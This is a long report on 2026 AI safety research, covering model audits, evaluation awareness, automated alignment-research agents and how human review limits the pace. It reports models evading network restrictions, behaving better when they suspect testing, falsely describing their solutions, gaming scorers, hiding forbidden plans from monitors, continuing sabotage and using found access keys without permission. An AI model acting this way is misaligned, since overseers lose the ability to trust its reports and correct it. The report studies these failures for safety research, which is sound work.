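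Natural faults can also be very rare. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and score the summaries for surprising behaviour. Mythos Preview had occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier, succeeding in about 0.01% of training episodes. A behaviour that rare would have only about a one in five chance of appearing at all in an audit of 2,300 sessions. Auditors improve those odds by choosing situations where trouble is likely, but this helps only with the kinds of trouble they have thought of.

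### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness also threatens audits, because a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is.

Petri 2.0 includes two countermeasures. One is a *realism classifier*, a model that checks each of the investigator's moves before the target sees it. The investigator has to rewrite any move that looks implausible. The other is a set of scenarios that Anthropic's researchers revised by hand, adding specific names and places, deleting hints that nobody was watching, and moving the temptation later and making it less conspicuous.

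Some clues that a scenario is a test are easier to remove than others. In the furniture example, an invoice tool that gives one supplier two different addresses is an *environment-driven* clue, and a careful investigator can avoid it. The fraud is a *task-driven* clue, which may also look like something from a test, but the investigator can't remove it because the test depends on it.

On Claude models, the two measures together produced a median 47.3% drop in how often targets remarked on being tested. The classifier alone produced a 37.2% drop, and the revised scenarios alone produced a 21.7% drop. These figures count only awareness that the models put into words. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too but had no concrete evidence of how much.

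Several models took less initiative when the tests were more realistic. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the temptation was now so well hidden that some targets missed it, not because their behaviour had improved. For example, if a target doesn't notice a suspicious invoice among two hundred ordinary ones, its failure to act on it isn't evidence of restraint.

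Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested is a poor way to measure realism, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. The *realism win rate* is how often the judge picks wrongly, so a rate of 50% would mean it was guessing. The win rate was 4.6% for standard Petri audits of coding work. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the investigator real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

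Those audits gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an impossible programming task and a chance to cheat on it. It cheated about as often in the realistic versions as in the others. That is mildly reassuring about Sonnet 4.5, but Kissane and colleagues warn that other models may differ, and that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain which situation it is in.

Adding real resources to a scenario does not help much when the situation itself is suspicious. In a scenario where the target learns that it is about to be shut down, real resources alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests, so more realistic details will not make such a scenario look like ordinary work.

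Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on to Petri's third version that makes tests more realistic. The target runs inside the actual software that programmers use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with that software's real instructions and tools. This gives the investigator less control, because it can no longer freely write the system prompt or invent tools.

Models have also become more aware that they might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview findings, reports that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of the main audit's transcripts. Anthropic used a stricter standard for Mythos 5.2. A judge scored the internal evidence in each transcript from 1 to 10, and only scores of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. As cheema notes, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared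 with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit scores for the effect of awareness.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line at the top saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The added line may also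 have hinted that someone disapproved of cheating, and it doesn't quite show that the model can work out for itself that it is in a test. Still, this is the pattern that auditors worry about, and Fable 5.1 hardly showed it.

Human reading did not catch the cheating at first. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of peralice's tasks, so when the automatic grader flagged a few attempts, peralice skimmed them and suspected the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had described its own solutions falsely.

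It is still unclear how often models recognise a test without saying so, and how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Disguising tests better can only partly help, because some real situations look like tests. The alternative is a model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that sets out how its models should behave, but confirming that a model does this requires comparing its behaviour with how it acts when it believes it is unobserved.

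### How much a clean result is worth

When an investigator catches a target lying to a user, it has direct evidence that the target will lie in that situation. Someone still has to check that the situation is not absurd and that the fault is real. In AuditBench, the tool that steered models towards honesty often led them to admit to misconduct they had not committed, and investigators wasted time on these false confessions.

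A clean result is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often the auditor catches faults. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and the auditor never flags a sound model. If it catches faults at the 35.5% rate of AuditBench's chat-only investigator, it will flag 71 of the 200 and pass the other 129 along with the 800 sound models. About 14% of the models that pass are faulty, compared with 20% before the audit. At the best tool's 58% rate, the share falls to 9.5%. Both reductions are useful, but neither comes close to guaranteeing that a model that passes is sound.

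Repeating the same audit helps less than one might expect, and switching methods can help far more. AuditBench includes a model biased against AI regulation. On one version of this model, the chat-only investigator identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Each run produced ten guesses, so an auditor without the answer key would have had to recognise the correct one among 160. When a helper model wrote the openings of the target's replies, the investigator identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

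Outside testers of Mythos Preview got very different results from two methods. They first gave early versions of the model ordinary AI safety research tasks, and it never sabotaged the work. They then placed it partway through a task in which small acts of sabotage had already begun. One early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that a model might never encounter this situation in real use, since it would have to start the sabotage itself. The testers also urged caution about the lack of sabotage in the ordinary tasks, because the model may have recognized that it was being tested. When asked directly, it could tell real work from their imitations 78% of the time.

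## Can AI agents carry out safety research on their own?

The agents described so far look for faults in a model or describe what happens inside it. A researcher also has to think of a remedy, test it, work out why it failed and decide what to try next. In two studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme had Claude agents do all of these steps. The agents outscored people in both studies, although neither comparison was on equal terms, and some agents cheated in each study.

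### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*. People can correct today's models because they can usually recognise a good answer, but if models become much smarter than people, the corrections will often be wrong. To study this now, researchers use a small model in place of the human teacher and a larger one in place of the smarter student. The small model labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and the large one trains on those labels. The large model may learn the mistakes, or it may draw on what it already knows and outperform its teacher.

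*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how much better:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies, the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

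The accuracies are invented, but 0.23 and 0.97 are real scores on this task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, were both small open models.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace, with the correct labels removed. It could train models, send predictions to a server that returned a PGR score, and read what the other agents had posted on a shared forum. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though according to Anthropic's *Automated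 Alignment Researchers* (2026) they still nearly tripled the human score. Detailed instructions made results worse overall. Agents required to follow a fixed workflow rushed into full training runs, while agents left to themselves first tested an idea with a small experiment.

Some of the resulting methods are easy to follow. One of them, with a PGR of 0.75, checks the weak teacher's labels against the strong model's internal representations of the examples. If examples that the strong model represents as similar mostly share a label, that label is probably right. The method trains only on the most trustworthy half of the examples. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail, and they found understanding and checking the agents' solutions much quicker than coming up with their own.

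The scores exaggerate the agents' advantage. Two people could work at most 336 hours between them in a week, compared with the agents' 800, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could try anything. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server, which, as the researchers acknowledge, made the test set more like practice material. The 0.97 score therefore needs support from tests on other material.

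### Do the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much worse for code.

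The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each kind of example, combines that estimate with the strong model's own preferences, and trains on the corrected labels. It improved results by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct much. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, since they tried only one way of asking, a forced choice between A and B.

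Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a test of the agents' most effective method. But Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial provides little evidence about the one that reached 0.97. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't carry over to production models. Still, the study has no example of an idea that did carry over, and its authors think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

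### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which is sensible in ordinary programming but doesn't test weak supervision. Agents also worked out some hidden answers from changes in their scores, and trained many near-identical models to keep those that scored highest by chance.

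The researchers had tried hard to prevent this. For example, they had balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the label from how hard the problem looked. They predicted none of the shortcuts the agents found, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only at an extreme of around ten across hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

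Researchers commonly test a method on data from a different source to catch shortcuts. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed this test because the same patterns held in the new data. Wen and colleagues therefore ran their main experiment only on the chat task, which was harder to game. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on hacks, and concludes that people will have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

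Agents built by other teams behave similarly. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU, the type of chip used to train models, to raise a small model's score on a benchmark. Some trained it on the test questions, some downloaded a finished model instead of training their own, and some used access keys they found to generate data without permission. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures such behaviour by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, notes that several of PostTrainBench's rules are specific enough to look like patches for earlier cheating.

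### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that try to repair a model's behaviour. A later version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The term "well-characterized" limits the claim to faults that people have already defined and learned to measure. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced a few such faults, including sycophancy and political bias. Chen and colleagues studied ten faults, each in a small open model and with three to five public benchmarks.

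Their system works on one fault at a time.

1. *Survey.* Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the literature and write up existing methods as recipes.
2. *Proposal.* Five researcher agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the other agents' results, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper. It has to do this before training, so that it can't invent a rationale to fit the result.
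3. *Approval.* A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that trains on answers written by the agent or by a larger model. Another monitor checks that the paper describes what the code really does.
4. *Training.* The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. *Scoring.* A separate program tests the trained model and returns only its overall scores. The agent hands over a model, not a list of answers, and never sees the test questions. This rules out some of the tricks from the earlier study.
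6. *Sharing.* The result goes on a forum and a leaderboard, and the agent begins again in a fresh session with its notes. The cycle continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

Like PGR, the score is the share of a gap that has been closed, but here the top of the gap is a perfect score, which may be impossible for any model to reach. A model that rises from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap. The system combines the shares for each fault's benchmarks with a *geometric mean*, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the three shares. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap gives 43%. Closing 90% on two benchmarks and nothing on the third gives zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one of them.

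| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and not what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
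| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

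For each fault, the researchers kept one benchmark secret from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten secret benchmarks. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri audits, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both investigator and judge, the chosen methods reduced almost every fault at almost every conversation length.

This success seems to depend on having several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three other teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods brought no average improvement on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

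Higher scores on the leaderboard did not always mean safer behaviour either. In the Petri audits for deception, where 10 is the worst score, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods had already achieved most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two faults. They offer several explanations, including that such small models may already be about as safe as they can get.

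### What the repairs cost

Training a model to be safer can make it less useful, so every method had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. These tests could detect a large decline but not a modest one. On the instruction test, a method failed only if the score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered that score for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop is within its margin of error, but a drop in every case suggests that the methods do make models worse at following instructions. The repair for reward hacking, the most successful in the table, also lowered the model's mathematics score by ten points.

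Anthropic announced that the agents had fixed all ten faults without degrading capabilities. The later version of the study contains the more cautious claim that the methods "largely" preserve capabilities.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method reached 48 out of 100, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method they accepted scored about 22. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed the one for refusing harmless requests. If the researchers had not thought of this check in advance, the highest-scoring method would have appeared to be the best, even though it made the model less helpful.

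### Were the agents better than people?

For a human baseline, the study recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that proposal.

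The comparison was uneven. The people submitted their methods without a chance to see how they performed and improve them. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault, saw a score after every attempt, and were judged on their highest. Test scores vary by chance, so the highest of 150 tends to be partly luck. Scoring by geometric mean also puts first attempts at a disadvantage, because an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. An agent can find out which benchmark that was and try again. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability tests.

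On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for people. But the 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method did only about a fifth better than the best human one. Both methods also share a central idea, which is to train the model to give the same honest answers under pressure that it gives without it.

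In a more informative test of what human ideas add, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well. However, all the agents had read the same survey of published work, and they mostly refined what they found there. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents don't seem to need an experienced researcher to pick a starting point when the literature already contains good ones. The test does not show whether they could manage with a fault that nobody has studied.

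Chen and colleagues see the comparison as a reason to divide the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods and people refining those methods. The agents are cheap enough for this, at about $4 an hour each in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers earned.

### Opus 4.8 reviews Opus 4.8

After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and flagged anything suspicious. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged records and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves proposals. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods,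 a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the study's reported successes.

Opus 4.8 was therefore checking the work of other copies of Opus 4.8, both before and after training, so an agent that disguised its plan was trying to fool a copy of itself. The 2.4% excludes any cheating that Sonnet 5 overlooked or that Opus 4.8 considered legitimate. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

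*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) provides further evidence that agents are poor at this kind of review. It introduced HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate the hack in a piece of work, and found that current agents do not do this well enough. This is a good reason to treat 2.4% as a minimum.

### A Claude model trains a stronger one

In the experiments so far, the agents were far more capable than the models they were repairing. Developers may eventually want an existing model to help align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the target. The early version had received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

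Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, the best of which closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, while the developers of the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

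The comparison with production training favours Sonnet 5, because that training has to deal with much more than ten faults. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to raise its Petri score, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent test. The researchers did reject solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often, which ruled out two easy ways to improve the score. They did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. The "stronger" model scored only slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability (158 against 156). The trial is therefore encouraging for small steps between generations, but it is little evidence of what would happen with a much stronger model.

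### Problems that come with an answer key

Both studies used problems that Wen and colleagues call *outcome-gradable*, meaning that a program can score the result without anyone judging the reasoning behind it. For agents to search by trial and error, the scores also have to come back quickly, and they should rise only when what researchers care about improves. Each attempt took half an hour of training, which was quick enough. Getting a score that rises for the right reasons was much harder, as the shortcuts and excessive refusals showed.

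Weak-to-strong supervision can be graded by outcome only because the researchers already had the right answers and hid them. The experiment is meant to represent people supervising models smarter than they are. Those people wouldn't have the right answers or know the ceiling, so they couldn't calculate a PGR. They could still use a method that agents had discovered on easier problems, but they would have no score to check whether it still worked.

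Much of alignment research resembles the real situation more than the experiment, because no program can score an argument about whether a model has a hidden aim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such hard-to-supervise tasks could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents were not trying to mislead anyone. Chen and colleagues add that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make it impractical to try hundreds of repairs.

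Someone also has to create the score. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments, which suits current agents well, from conceptual work, which includes deciding what to measure. He thinks designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of experimental research. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people did this part. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 of the model's replies to check that the official answers were right and that the model was showing the fault rather than misunderstanding the question.

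Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing such evaluations. Anthropic hopes that agents might eventually help with this too. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many fields, researchers could use them to train agents to judge "fuzzier" work, such as whether a research project is well planned. Methods that score 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding do not yet work that broadly.

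### Research agents at other organisations

Google DeepMind has automated narrower pieces of safety research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly modify the best programs found so far, to search for better activation probe designs and more effective prompts for automated red-teaming. Both tasks can be graded by outcome, because a program can count how many cases a probe gets right or how many attacks succeed.

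OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes the broader claim that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most of the evidence is about how much OpenAI's staff use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday. That figure covers all of OpenAI's research, not just safety, and the time agents spend running is a poor guide to what they achieve. A more useful figure is that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher, but unlike the two Anthropic studies, its account does not compare agents with people on a safety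 problem.

*PostTrainBench* compares agents with the professionals who turn a raw model into a finished product. Its best agent scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' official versions of the same models. But agents sometimes beat the official version on single benchmarks. This fits what Chen and colleagues found when they gave their agents only one benchmark, and suggests that agents are much better at raising a particular score than at producing a generally good model. The results date from March 2026 and the agents included Claude Code running Opus 4.6, so the overall gap has probably narrowed.

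*Aligning Autoresearch*, from October, found that people still play a pivotal role in directing research agents, above all in coming up with ideas. The task was to create new benchmarks. Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about human ideas, but both findings can be true if agents can manage without human ideas once they have a good score to raise, but still need people to decide what the score should measure.

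## How is the work divided between people and models?

Models now do most of the work whose results someone can check quickly, and people do most of the rest. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called these two kinds of task crisp and fuzzy in November 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A *crisp task* has a clear test of success, such as whether a new version of a program runs faster than the old one. A *fuzzy task* has no such test, and experts may disagree about the answer, for example about whether an invented fraud at a furniture importer is a fair test of a model's honesty.

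A typical safety project contains both kinds.

| Step | Kind of task | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Fuzzy | People, sometimes starting from a model's suggestions |
| Designing the measure | Mostly fuzzy | People, with models writing many of the test items |
| Running the experiments | Mostly crisp | Models |
| Reading the results | Crisp for totals, fuzzy for transcripts | Models first, then people for a small selection |
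| Judging what the results imply | Fuzzy | People, with models drafting and criticising |
| Deciding on release | Fuzzy | People |

Running experiments has changed the most. Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of the research code and could run evaluations and other standard experiments mostly by itself. At the start of 2025, people still wrote most of the code by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers directing and reviewing code instead of typing it. Some of the work that models have taken over is loosely specified. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest, least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months.

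By January, Claude was also doing most of the transcript reading. This is riskier to hand over, because there are no known correct answers to check its reading against. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that models oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on large tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check. If that is right, models' reports are least reliable on the tasks where people most need them to be accurate.

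Models can also suggest research questions. According to Leike, models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses. But an interview is a poor test of whether someone would choose well over months of research. Leike still lists "research taste", the sense of which questions and results matter, among the things his team can't reliably evaluate.

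### How much faster is the work?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work.

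METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR's central estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

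METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw everything might still be unsure.

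In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of its own staff to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

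People's estimates of their own speed-up vary widely. Leike mentions an informal poll from late 2025 in which alignment managers would have given up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Giving up a quarter implies that they think three people with the tools do at least as much as four without, a gain of about a third. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), participants' median estimates were 1.4 to 2 times for the change in the value of their work and 3 times for the change in its speed. By November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

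A gain that large is more plausible than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if only the algorithms are speeding up, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute does not change, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. She then raises the figure to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Each step is a modelling assumption, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calls the result very uncertain.

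Controlled experiments would be better evidence than surveys or models of this kind, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025. When it tried a larger study, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The study may therefore have missed the developers who would have shown the biggest gains.

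None of this measures how much faster safety research has become. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and much of safety research has none. METR's assessment also shows that a fuzzy judgement can remain even after a person or a model has done all the arithmetic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

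### Why human review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which go on judgements that only people can make. If models did the rest instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it could go at most ten times faster. Leike made a similar point in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI. He wanted models to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks and people to concentrate on the rest. He now says that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of his team's time, but that fraction will grow as everything else gets faster.

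Models also give people more to review. Chen and colleagues assigned agents to repair faulty models, and the agents produced 1,601 methods. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each would need about 800 hours, or twenty weeks of full-time work.

She could instead read 300 methods chosen at random, in 150 hours. If 1% of all the methods were faulty, the chance that the sample included none of them would be just under 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So if she finds nothing wrong, the fault rate is probably below 1%, which means at most about 16 faulty methods.

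That conclusion covers only faults she can recognise. If she notices only one in five faulty methods, a clean sample is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 5%, or 80 methods. If she can't recognise a certain kind of fault at all, reading more methods won't reveal it.

A random sample is also a poor way to find rare but serious faults. In eight of the 1,601 methods, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. A random sample of 300 would miss all eight about 19% of the time. This is a good reason to have a model read every method first and pass on the suspicious ones, but the reviewer then depends on the model to flag the right ones.

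Researchers outside the AI developers also use models to check their work. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code Anthropic was producing to argue that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. He said that some of his colleagues disagreed. He also said that Claude had checked the mathematics, which meant checking an estimate of its own usefulness, and that no second person had checked it.

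### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees a model's verdict before forming her own may simply agree with it. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it, or to overlook problems the machine doesn't flag.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted both their training and instruments that were always right.

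Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

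Neither experiment involved AI safety researchers, who may be warier of models than most people. But someone can usually establish the right answer to a radiologist's case eventually, which often isn't possible for a transcript that might show deception. A reviewer who can't learn that she was wrong will find it harder to discover that she trusts the judge model too much.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

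If people can't review everything, a developer might have agents review each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that this does not reliably make teams of agents as safe as a single agent.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both, to see which one the agents would sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would then be at least $1,445.

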